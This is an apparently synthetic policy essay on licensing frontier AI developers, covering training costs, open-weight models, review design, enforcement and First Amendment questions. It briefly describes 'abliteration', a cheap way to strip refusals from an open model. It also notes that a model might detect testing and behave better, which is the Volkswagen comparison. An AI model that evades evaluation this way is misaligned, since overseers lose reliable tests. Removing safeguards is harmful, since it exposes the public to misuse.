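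Money transmission licenses cover the business rather than its software. A company such as PayPal needs a license from nearly every state, and must show that it has enough capital and post a bond in case it can't pay its customers. It can rewrite its app every week without asking for permission. States can enforce the licensing requirement because the company holds customers' money and needs accounts at ordinary banks, which are reluctant to serve unlicensed transmitters.

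### Licensing the developer instead

If software changes too often to review, regulators might approve its developers instead. The FDA tried a version of this in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche. It would examine how well a company developed its software and monitored it after release. A company that did well could then sell lower-risk products after a shorter review or none.

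The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 because it concluded that existing law, which requires it to judge devices rather than companies, didn't allow such a program. It said it would need new powers from Congress. It had been able to try the idea only on new types of low- or moderate-risk device, and few of the companies' products qualified. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether inspecting a company can predict that its next product will be safe.

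A license for individual programmers attracted even less interest. American states license professional engineers, who must sign the plans for structures such as bridges. The national council that writes their exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five years, and the council dropped it after 2019. Almost no law required a licensed engineer to approve software, and most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products. Few employers asked for the license either, so programmers had little reason to spend months studying for it.

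### Does software need a licensed machine or business around it?

These cases suggest that governments can license software when it is part of a licensed machine or business, but not when it circulates alone. Diabetes software is a good test because much the same program has existed in both forms. Patients and their families wrote Loop, an app that reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump, and published the code so that others could build it themselves. In 2019 the FDA warned about the risks of unauthorized systems for managing diabetes, but people kept using Loop. A nonprofit called Tidepool then developed a version to distribute as a regular medical product, applied to the FDA, and got clearance in 2023. The FDA could review this version because Tidepool wanted to offer it openly to doctors and patients.

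Tidepool's app isn't built into a machine, so licensing depends less on a physical device than on an organization that needs to operate legally. China's licensing of video games supports this. A game needs government approval before anyone can sell it there, even though it is only a file. In 2018 officials stopped issuing approvals for about nine months, and in 2020 Apple removed tens of thousands of unlicensed games from its Chinese app store. Some players still get unapproved games from foreign websites, but a company that wants to make money from the Chinese public has to apply.

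A government can license standalone software if its maker wants customers, payments or a place in an app store, and if most users won't bother to find another source. That is enough for games, where a few evaders do little harm, but it didn't work for encryption because the people the NSA most wanted to monitor were also the most willing to look for a better program.

An AI company that charges for access to a model on its own servers resembles a money transmitter, but a model with published weights is more like PGP. Requiring companies to hold a license also can't stop someone from writing a similar program independently, as Zimmermann did with published mathematics and an ordinary computer.

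## Measuring whether small groups can build AI cheaply

If a small group could build a powerful AI model as easily as Zimmermann wrote PGP, licensing AI developers would leave out many of the people it was meant to cover. Koonin argues that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" for a determined group, which doesn't need a secret industrial complex.

Small groups can do some AI work cheaply. Altering a model that somebody else has released can cost about $200, but training one of the best models from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

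### Koonin's argument

Koonin thinks rules on how banks, hospitals and police forces use AI are workable, but he objects to regulating the research and training that produce more capable models. He thinks that work is harder to detect than a nuclear or even a biological weapons program. A biological laboratory can be small, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and he sees no equivalent check for AI.

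Koonin also sees two political obstacles. Countries abandon agreements they find too burdensome, as they have with greenhouse gas emissions, and AI's military value would give them more reason to cheat. AI also already helps cancer doctors, farmers and software developers, who would oppose any long restraint. He concludes that governments can make developers on their own territory more open and accountable but can't control what the rest of the world develops.

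The political obstacles would remain even if every training run were expensive and visible. But Koonin's claim about the cloud account is largely about cost, and he gives no prices. He also lists the concentration of frontier development in a few companies as a reason for public concern, which is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that a bedroom can be a laboratory. Ferguson (2026), from the same institution, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that a handful of companies are racing each other and that "the only constraints are financial and physical".

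### What a credit card can buy

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks the chips, money and compute behind AI. In one of its newsletters, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert training compute into dollars with this formula:

*cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that the developer achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for most training and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

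Koonin's example is a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster. Meta's Llama 3 model of that size took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. That takes 7.1 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, running at 25 percent utilization. At $2 per chip-hour, training would cost about $14 million, or between $8 million and $35 million using the ranges above. To finish in 90 days, the developer would have to rent around 3,300 chips at once. Training on a tenth as much text would cut the cost to about $1.4 million but produce a worse model.

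Starting from an existing model is much cheaper. *Thomson* (2026) describes a project that trained an existing model further, using 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP and about 88,000 hours on newer Nvidia chips, which would cost roughly $350,000 if the chips rent for $4 an hour. A smaller project by the same developers changed a model's values. They first used eight chips for 15 minutes to remove the model's tendency to refuse requests, a technique called "abliteration". They then used 16 chips for about three hours to train the model to prefer answers that fit a set of written principles. The two steps took 49.4 chip-hours, or about $200 at the same price.

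Stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model costs little enough to charge to a credit card, but someone else must first have trained and released the model.

### What the best models cost

The cost of training a leading model has risen quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites Epoch's estimates of $50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2 (released in 2019), $2.1 million for GPT-3 (2020) and $41 million for GPT-4 (2023). By July 2026 the record was roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, or about $400 million, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch's data. The true record may be higher, because the leading companies now publish little about their training runs.

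*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) also estimates that this year's leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, and projects that each will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. The projection relies partly on a consultancy's estimate. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, which would raise the cost of a $400 million training run above $1 billion within ten months.

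These estimates include only the share of the hardware's cost that corresponds to the part of its life used in a training run. A company that wants to own the hardware has to pay the full cost. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion.

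Developers also spend far more on experiments than on the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. The rest paid for testing ideas at smaller scales, generating training data, and training models that the company never released. An older Epoch AI study found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, and energy for only 2 to 6 percent.

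OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). This includes answering users' questions as well as research. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest data center companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI equipment and buildings in 2026.

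### How many developers can afford it

In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers including Google, Huawei and Saudi Aramco. Only xAI's Grok-3 and, less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 appeared to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch couldn't rule out that another 22 models had also passed 10²⁵ FLOP, because it often has to estimate compute from test scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

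At $2 a chip-hour and 25 percent utilization, reaching the lower threshold costs about $22 million, which many companies could afford, and reaching the higher one costs about $225 million. The number of models above any fixed threshold therefore grows quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one) and more than 200 by 2030.

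The number of models at the very top grows much more slowly. The same forecast projects 11 models a year using at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run in 2030, although its scenarios range from 3 to 56. A regulator that wants to deal with only a few developers has to keep raising its compute threshold.

Epoch also estimates how much computing capacity the leading developers use, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, an AI chip that came out in 2022. The last column shows each estimate as a share of the 16 million equivalents that Epoch thinks were operating worldwide.

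| Developer | Capacity in December 2025 | Likely range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

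The five together had less than half of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also concludes. The rest ran other companies' models, recommendation systems, scientific software and much else. A training run the size of GPT-4's would take fewer than 8,000 H100s for 90 days at 35 percent utilization, or about one chip in every 2,000. The world easily has enough spare hardware for a newcomer to train a model that would have led the field in 2023.

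But the newcomer would probably have to rent computing power from one of a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Ownership of chips is more concentrated than their use, so a regulator who can't identify every developer might still be able to identify most of the companies that rent them chips.

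### The full cost of a cheap model

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3 and reported that training it took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. Many people took this as proof that a small group could match the leading American companies.

The figure is plausible for the final run. *Thomson* gives a rule of thumb for checking it:

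*training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters active at a time × tokens of training text*

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and the model uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, according to *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025). The rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of what GPT-4 took. Doing that much work in 2.788 million chip-hours would require the chips to run at about a third of their peak speed, which is within the normal range.

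But DeepSeek said in its report that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments. The company hasn't published the full cost, but two of its Chinese competitors had to disclose theirs when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
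| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Denain and Wu combined the companies' spending with estimates of the compute used to train their released models. If training a released model took a similar share of DeepSeek's compute spending, a $5.6 million run would imply $25 million to $58 million of spending on compute, plus salaries. That is little compared with OpenAI's spending, but well beyond what a hobbyist or a typical criminal gang could afford.

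A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from their publications or just from knowing that something is possible. It would then use a larger share of its compute for final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Without the final runs for its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent. Three companies are too few to show how much a follower saves.

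### Learning from a stronger model

Followers can also save money through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Those answers often include worked reasoning, so the cheaper model learns how to approach a problem as well as what to answer.

Distillation can be very cheap. In January 2025 researchers at Stanford and other institutions collected 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. They used these to train an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba for 26 minutes on 16 chips. The resulting model, s1, beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. The chip time cost less than $50, but most of s1's ability came from Alibaba's model, which had already cost millions to train.

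Large companies distill too. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. If an average exchange ran to 2,000 tokens and Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens, MiniMax would have paid about $390,000, far less than the cost of discovering the same techniques by experiment.

Followers who distill a stronger model need access to it. Its developer can look for accounts that send suspicious numbers of similar questions, block them, and hide the model's reasoning. None of this works once the model's weights are public. A model trained only to imitate another is also unlikely to surpass it by much, so distillation mainly helps followers catch up.

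### Training spread over many sites

A developer might also try to avoid large data centers by connecting chips in many places. In ordinary training, each chip works on different text, and they all share their proposed adjustments to the weights after every step. This requires very fast connections, because a model with 10 billion parameters can require sending 40 gigabytes at each step, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

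In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a training method that reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for, say, 100 steps. The sites then exchange only the overall change in their weights, average the changes, and resume training from the same updated weights. Compressing each number to a quarter of its size reduces the traffic further, to about one four-hundredth of the original.

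In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train its INTELLECT-1 model with chips on three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took 6 × 10²² FLOP. The largest run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 8,000 times as much.

Distributed training makes a run harder to notice, but it doesn't make it cheap. The developer needs at least as many chip-hours as for training at one site, and usually more because some efficiency is lost. Distributed training is most useful to someone who already has many chips but can't put them in one place, such as a government avoiding inspectors or a large company without enough electric power at any single site. Google has already trained a leading model across several data centers.

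### Waiting for a free copy

Most small groups have no reason to train a powerful model if they can download one. Kimi, GLM and several other series of open-weight models from Chinese companies perform almost as well as the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Researchers measure the lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same level.

| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
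|---|---|
| Epoch's combined index of many tests, May 2026 | 4 months |
| A different combined index, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Public tests, 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private tests, 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Cyberattack skills, UK government tests, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyberattack skills, Epoch's index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The private and public results come from *How far behind are open models?*, which compares 17 tests. Developers can train on a public test's questions, or on similar ones, so the longer lag on private tests is probably more accurate. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the source of the 3.4-month figure, finds that the lag has shrunk from nearly ten months in December 2024. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

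A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On short cyber tasks, it performed about as well as a closed model from February. On longer exercises, in which a model must work through a simulated network, it matched one from the previous November. In April, two closed models had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute had ever seen. CAISI, its American counterpart, likewise judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models", though probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release.

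Small groups can afford to run these models. A model the size of DeepSeek's V3 needs about 340 gigabytes of memory with each parameter compressed to half a byte. That is too much for a home computer but fits on a server with eight AI chips, which rents for $16 an hour at $2 a chip. Smaller models fit on a single gaming chip that costs less than $2,500. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best of these matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warned that the real lag may be longer because developers often tune small models for particular tests.

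### How fast a capability gets cheaper

Suppose that no company releases the weights of a dangerous model, nobody steals them, and a small group has to train its own. Let *M* be what it cost to reach the capability for the first time, and let *k* be the factor by which the cost falls each year. After *t* years,

*cost = M ÷ kᵗ*

and the time until the cost falls to a budget *B* is

*t = ln(M ÷ B) ÷ ln k*

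The factor *k* combines the gains from better methods and cheaper hardware. If better methods cut the required compute threefold each year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, *k* is 4.2. A capability that first cost $200 million then costs $48 million after one year, $11 million after two and $2.7 million after three. It reaches $1 million after about 3.7 years, or after about two years if *k* is 14.

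Epoch AI's current figure for hardware is 1.49, which shortens the wait from 3.7 years to 3.5. The rate for methods is much less certain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

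Their data ended in 2023, and AI systems now help find better methods. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) has been doubling roughly every month. A factor of ten is therefore worth including.

| Yearly gain from methods | *k*, with hardware at 1.49 | $200 million to $1 million | $400 million to $1 million | $400 million to $10 million |
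|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2.7 | 5.4 years | 6.1 years | 3.7 years |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 years | 4.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 5.3 | 7.9 | 2.6 years | 2.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 10 | 14.9 | 2.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |

The rate of improvement matters much more than the starting cost. With *k* at 4.5, doubling the starting cost delays the small group by less than six months. Even if covering the experiments meant repeating ten times as much work as the final run, the group would wait only another year and a half.

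Estimating *k* directly from pairs of models with similar scores gives erratic results. In data from Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025 scores about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, and took an eighth as much compute. Extended over a year, that would be an improvement of several thousandfold. The same comparison using Z.ai's GLM-4.7, from December 2025, gives about elevenfold. These comparisons mix real progress with differences between companies, distillation, and errors in estimating Anthropic's compute, but they do suggest that a skilled company can match an earlier model with much less compute than the threefold rate implies.

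The formula also assumes that the small group knows the best current methods. Much of the basic science is public, as Koonin says, but leading companies now keep many of their improvements secret. A group that learns of them a year late is a year further behind than the table shows.

### Why cheaper training also helps the leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The "access effect" is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The "performance effect" is that everyone, including the richest companies, can reach a higher level on the same budget. Large companies therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

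At current growth rates, a group with a fixed budget can buy 1.49 times as much compute each year and use it three times as efficiently, so its effective compute grows about 4.5-fold a year. The leaders' training compute has grown fivefold a year, partly because they keep spending more, and with the same threefold improvement in methods, their effective compute grows 15-fold. After two years, the small group has 20 times as much effective compute as it started with, while the leaders have 225 times as much. The small group can then do things that only the leaders could do before, but the ratio of the leaders' effective compute to its own has grown about 11-fold.

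The leaders can't increase their spending at this rate forever. In its May 2026 article on compute shares, Epoch AI supposes that the top two developers start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total. They would have about 80 percent within five years, and after that could grow no faster than the world's supply of chips. Total spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch doubts it could more than double annually from there unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. If the leaders' spending levels off, small groups will stop falling further behind, and the access effect will matter more.

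### How long a few firms stay in control

The answer depends on whether a capability is dangerous at a fixed level or only when it is ahead of everyone else's. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen remains just as dangerous after the leading firms have built better ones. For that kind of capability, the access effect is the one that matters. A few firms control such a capability for perhaps four to ten months if open-weight developers keep releasing models at their current pace. If those developers all withheld their models, and nobody stole the leading firms' weights or distilled their models, a group with $1 million would probably need two to six years to train its own.

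Finding flaws in software is different, because defenders can use the newest models too. If a leading company gives them early access, they can fix many of the flaws before open-weight models can find them. The six- or seven-month lag that Epoch measures for cyber skills then gives defenders a head start, though it does little for hospitals and small businesses that are slow to install updates.

Large firms will keep control longest over work that needs a great deal of compute each time it is done. Someone with one rented server can run a few copies of an open-weight model, but running a million agents at once takes data centers full of chips, regardless of who has the weights. Frontier training also needs a great deal of compute, and it should remain limited to perhaps a dozen organizations as long as the leaders keep increasing their spending.

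The open-weight models that matter most also come from a small number of companies. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open-weight models, of which only 23 beat every earlier one at release. It credits DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and the maker of Kimi with closing most of the gap. A regulator could easily find all four, but they are Chinese, so an American license to train models would not directly apply to what they do in China.

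## Designing a license for frontier AI and testing whether it would hold

Perhaps a dozen organizations can afford to train frontier models, so a licensing office would have few applicants. It would still have to choose which activity to license, know what evidence to ask for, and be able to stop a company that broke the rules.

### Where the idea came from

According to Brookings, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that Congress should set up an agency to license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke those licenses. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar proposal. But in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that making companies get government permission before they release powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

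The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a licensing framework in September 2023. As Guha and colleagues describe it, an independent body would license companies that wanted to deploy advanced general-purpose models or AI for high-risk situations. License holders would have to test models before deployment, manage their risks, report harmful incidents and submit to audits. A bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would instead have licensed "dominant" platforms, judged by their number of users and sales. Guha and colleagues object that this bill could miss the next important developer, since OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT.

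The fullest early case for a license is *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of whom worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Even they thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers too much. They would reserve licenses for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules look inadequate.

### What to license

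*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes three stages at which a government could require a license. Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, uses Microsoft and OpenAI as his example. Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers.

| Licensed activity | Who applies | What officials could check | What they would miss |
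|---|---|---|---|
| Running a large computing site | The data center's owner | Physical security, number of chips, customers' identities | What the customers' models can do |
| Training a large model | The developer | Planned compute, protection against theft, test plans | Abilities that nobody has predicted |
| Releasing a model | The developer | The finished model | Theft or harm before release |

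A release license is the most familiar kind because it resembles drug approval. But a developer can use a model on its own computers as soon as training ends, whereas a drug has no effect while it sits in a warehouse. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a company may never release its most valuable model and may instead use it privately to invent other products. Thieves could also copy the weights before the developer applies for a license.

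A training license would help with both problems. The developer would have to show in advance that it could protect the weights, and regulators would learn that the model existed. Anderljung and colleagues compare such a license with the US rules for certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most people who hold these substances must register, pass a security assessment and accept inspections, even if they don't intend to sell anything.

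The law also has to define who needs a license. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before starting, so with a compute threshold it would know in advance whether to apply. A threshold based on what the model can do would match the danger better, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until much of the training is over. A sensible law would use compute to decide who must apply before training, and test results to decide what they may release.

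### Taking one model through the process

The most detailed design is *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), which adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's procedure for certifying a type of aircraft. For a model above the compute threshold, it would work as follows:

1. The developer applies for a "training authorization". It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's abilities will grow during training, and shows that its security measures are in place.
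2. The regulator monitors the training. Meanwhile it writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that states how the developer may offer the model and what safeguards it must keep.
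5. The developer follows those conditions for as long as it offers the model.

Suppose a license requires that the model not help amateurs make a pathogen. The developer could test this by asking two groups of volunteers to plan a harmless but similar laboratory procedure, one with the model's help and the other with only a search engine. If the first group did much better, the model would fail. The developer could then add safeguards and repeat the test.

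The estimates in the first step are useful even if they are wrong. Salvador wants developers to test the model at intervals and compare the results with those estimates. If a company's estimates are repeatedly wrong, the regulator has a good reason to slow the company down.

Smith would attach similar conditions to a license. He emphasizes security and post-release monitoring because he expects many models to show dangerous abilities that earlier tests missed.

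### How much the tests can prove

Aviation regulators know what to require partly because investigators have spent decades studying crashes. AI regulators have a much shorter record to draw on. Salvador lists the lack of precise requirements and of reliable experiments to test them among the main obstacles to his scheme.

Simple statistics show how difficult the problem is. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that

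*failure rate < 3 ÷ n*

A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure might still fail as often as once in about 3,300 uses. At 100 million uses a day, that would mean up to 30,000 failures a day. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble actual use, but an attacker will search for a request that gets past the safeguards. The model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better, as Volkswagen's software did in emissions tests.

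Tests are better at finding a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. If a model breaks into a well-defended practice network, officials have solid grounds to refuse a license, but if it doesn't, they learn only that these testers couldn't get it to. A realistic license would therefore certify that a developer had looked hard for a few specific dangers and could respond quickly if others appeared. Such a license would fall far short of guaranteeing safety, but it would give buyers more assurance than they get with most products.

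Guha and colleagues suggest that regulators start with "sandboxes", where companies try new products under official supervision before the full rules apply. Financial regulators have used sandboxes to learn about new technology. A sandbox would let officials learn which tests are informative before they refuse anyone a license.

### Who would decide

Smith considers giving the job to the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. Commerce already has AI testers and runs export controls, while Energy has the national laboratories, large computers and experience with nuclear secrets. A new agency could concentrate on AI but would have to recruit all its staff. Guha and colleagues worry that a single AI office would duplicate the work of existing regulators. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, had already cleared more than 500 medical devices that use AI by October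 2022.

The number of reviewers needed depends on how thorough the reviews are. Epoch AI projects that 11 models a year will use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run in 2030. If reviewing each model took as long as reviewing an average reactor design, about 179,000 staff hours, the office would need roughly 1,100 full-time reviewers. At 10,000 hours each, it would need about 60. Either is possible for a government that employs thousands of people to regulate drugs. Hiring people who understand frontier models is harder, because they can earn far more at the companies they would regulate.

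Officials would also have to work fast. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to ten months. If a review took ten months, as a typical drug review did in 2018, a Chinese company might publish an equally capable model before the American model could launch. A license could still be worthwhile if it kept a dangerous model from being the first of its kind, but a slow review of a harmless model would mostly help foreign competitors.

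### Taking a license away

Anderljung and colleagues draw their sanctions from financial regulation, where regulators can publish a company's violations, fine it, bar its executives from similar jobs or, in the worst cases, revoke its license. If an AI company runs a model on its own or rented servers, it can obey a revocation within hours by cutting off customers. If it has published the weights, revocation stops future releases but doesn't affect the copies people have already downloaded.

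Frontier companies have good reason to fear a shutdown. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion, so if it stayed useful for five years, it would lose about $21 million in value every day, whether or not anyone could use it. A company that rents its chips would still owe the rent. Unlike the owner of a closed reactor, the owner of the hardware could find other work for it, but probably at a lower price.

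The size of the loss could also make officials reluctant to act, as it did when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the Davis-Besse reactor keep running. Thousands of businesses may depend on a model, and turning it off would hurt them too. Because a model is software, a regulator can instead order the company to switch customers back to the previous version. The company would lose money and be embarrassed, but its customers would still have a model to use.

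### "It will spread anyway"

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor set out the best-known case against licensing in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argue that criminals will ignore the requirement and become harder to catch as training gets cheaper. They cite an image-recognition task that became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and estimate that Falcon, one of the best open models when they wrote in 2023, cost less than $1 million to train. In their view, enforcement would eventually require extreme surveillance of data centers and unprecedented international cooperation, and would gain "a few years" at most.

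A license can't permanently confine any fixed ability to a few companies. The cost of reaching a given level of image recognition fell only about 1.7-fold a year, and language models seem to be getting cheaper faster. But only a few rich developers have the newest abilities, and a few years' delay is valuable if people use it well. In that time, DNA suppliers could start screening every order, and software companies could fix the flaws that the new models find.

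Regulators could also verify what the largest developers are doing, at least at sites they know about. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 35 percent of its peak speed does about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. Inspectors could compare that with the developer's records:

*unexplained compute = work the chips could have done − work the developer has declared*

A secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy the whole cluster for 33 days. A 1 percent accounting error over a year would hide only about a ninth of such a run, whereas a 1 percent error at a large plutonium plant can hide enough material for ten bombs. Auditing a big training site should therefore be easier than auditing such a plant, if inspectors can trust the logs.

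This case for verification is strongest when the legal threshold is high and the chips are in a few declared places. If better methods made a dangerous ability achievable with 10²⁵ FLOP, the same 1 percent error would be enough to hide a training run. Developers also increasingly train models on answers that models generate, and to an outside observer, generating those answers can look like serving customers. Salvador therefore wants more research on detecting large uses of compute and legal protection for employees who report violations.

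### "It will protect the big companies"

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that licensing would leave a few companies in control of the technology, which would create its own risks. If thousands of apps depend on one model, a flaw in it affects all of them. If several employers use the same model to screen applicants, they may all wrongly reject the same person. The licensed companies would also gain influence over what people can say and over the politicians who regulate them.

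Tom Wheeler, the former FCC chairman who wrote the Brookings essay, saw something similar with spectrum licenses. He calls Altman's proposal "two-thirds of the right idea". He agrees that AI needs standards and a new agency to enforce them, but he wants the standards to apply to everyone who offers AI, large or small. Otherwise "pirate AI", built on free models, would operate outside the rules, much as pirate radio does. His preferred precedent is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet the FCC's limits on radio emissions. The FCC didn't regulate how the toy worked as long as it caused no interference.

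The comparison with spectrum is weaker than it looks. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so licensing one means refusing the other, but an agency could license every AI developer that met the standard. Wheeler himself notes that AI models aren't scarce like the airwaves. Standards based on effects also require measuring those effects, which is easy for a toy's radio signal and hard for a general-purpose model.

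The cost of applying is a more serious barrier. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $225 million. NuScale says it spent over $500 million preparing the application for its reactor design, so a similar process would cost more than twice as much as the training run. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market, including research, at $985 million. OpenAI could afford such sums, but a new competitor might not be able to. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers. A high threshold that rises over time would help more, because most of them wouldn't have to apply.

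### Whether the Constitution allows it

In the United States, developers could challenge a licensing law as a restriction on speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to treat training algorithms and model weights differently. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, as it protected Peter Junger's source code, because engineers write them and discuss them with one another. It probably doesn't protect weights, because they are machine instructions that humans can't read.

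That distinction is plausible, but no court has settled it. Mark and Scher rely partly on how the Ninth Circuit's judges treated machine-readable code in their Bernstein opinion, which the court later withdrew. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. A researcher who publishes weights for others to study could argue that the weights do communicate something.

A license could survive even if the First Amendment does apply. Courts have allowed governments to require permission for some kinds of speech, provided that the law includes four safeguards:

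- clear standards for granting or refusing permission
- a prompt decision
- a right to challenge it in court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

If the passing score for a mandatory test were secret, companies couldn't easily prepare, and a judge might find the standard unclear. A licensing rule that let the agency keep asking for more information indefinitely would also be open to legal challenge.

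Courts would also ask whether the law targets the content of a model's output or its actions. The government can defend a "content-neutral" rule by showing that it serves an important interest. To defend a rule aimed at particular content, the government must show that the interest is compelling and the rule is narrowly tailored to it. Requiring a test of whether a model can break into a computer looks like regulating conduct, but a test of whether it will explain how to make a pathogen is harder to classify because the dangerous output is text.

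Mark and Scher think the government could win even under the stricter standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from teaching terrorist organizations how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect judges to find the risk of biological weapons more convincing than the risk of losing control of AI, which some courts may consider too abstract.

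Preventing people from publishing AI research would be much harder to defend. To stop a publication, the government must normally show that it would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a judge did bar the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

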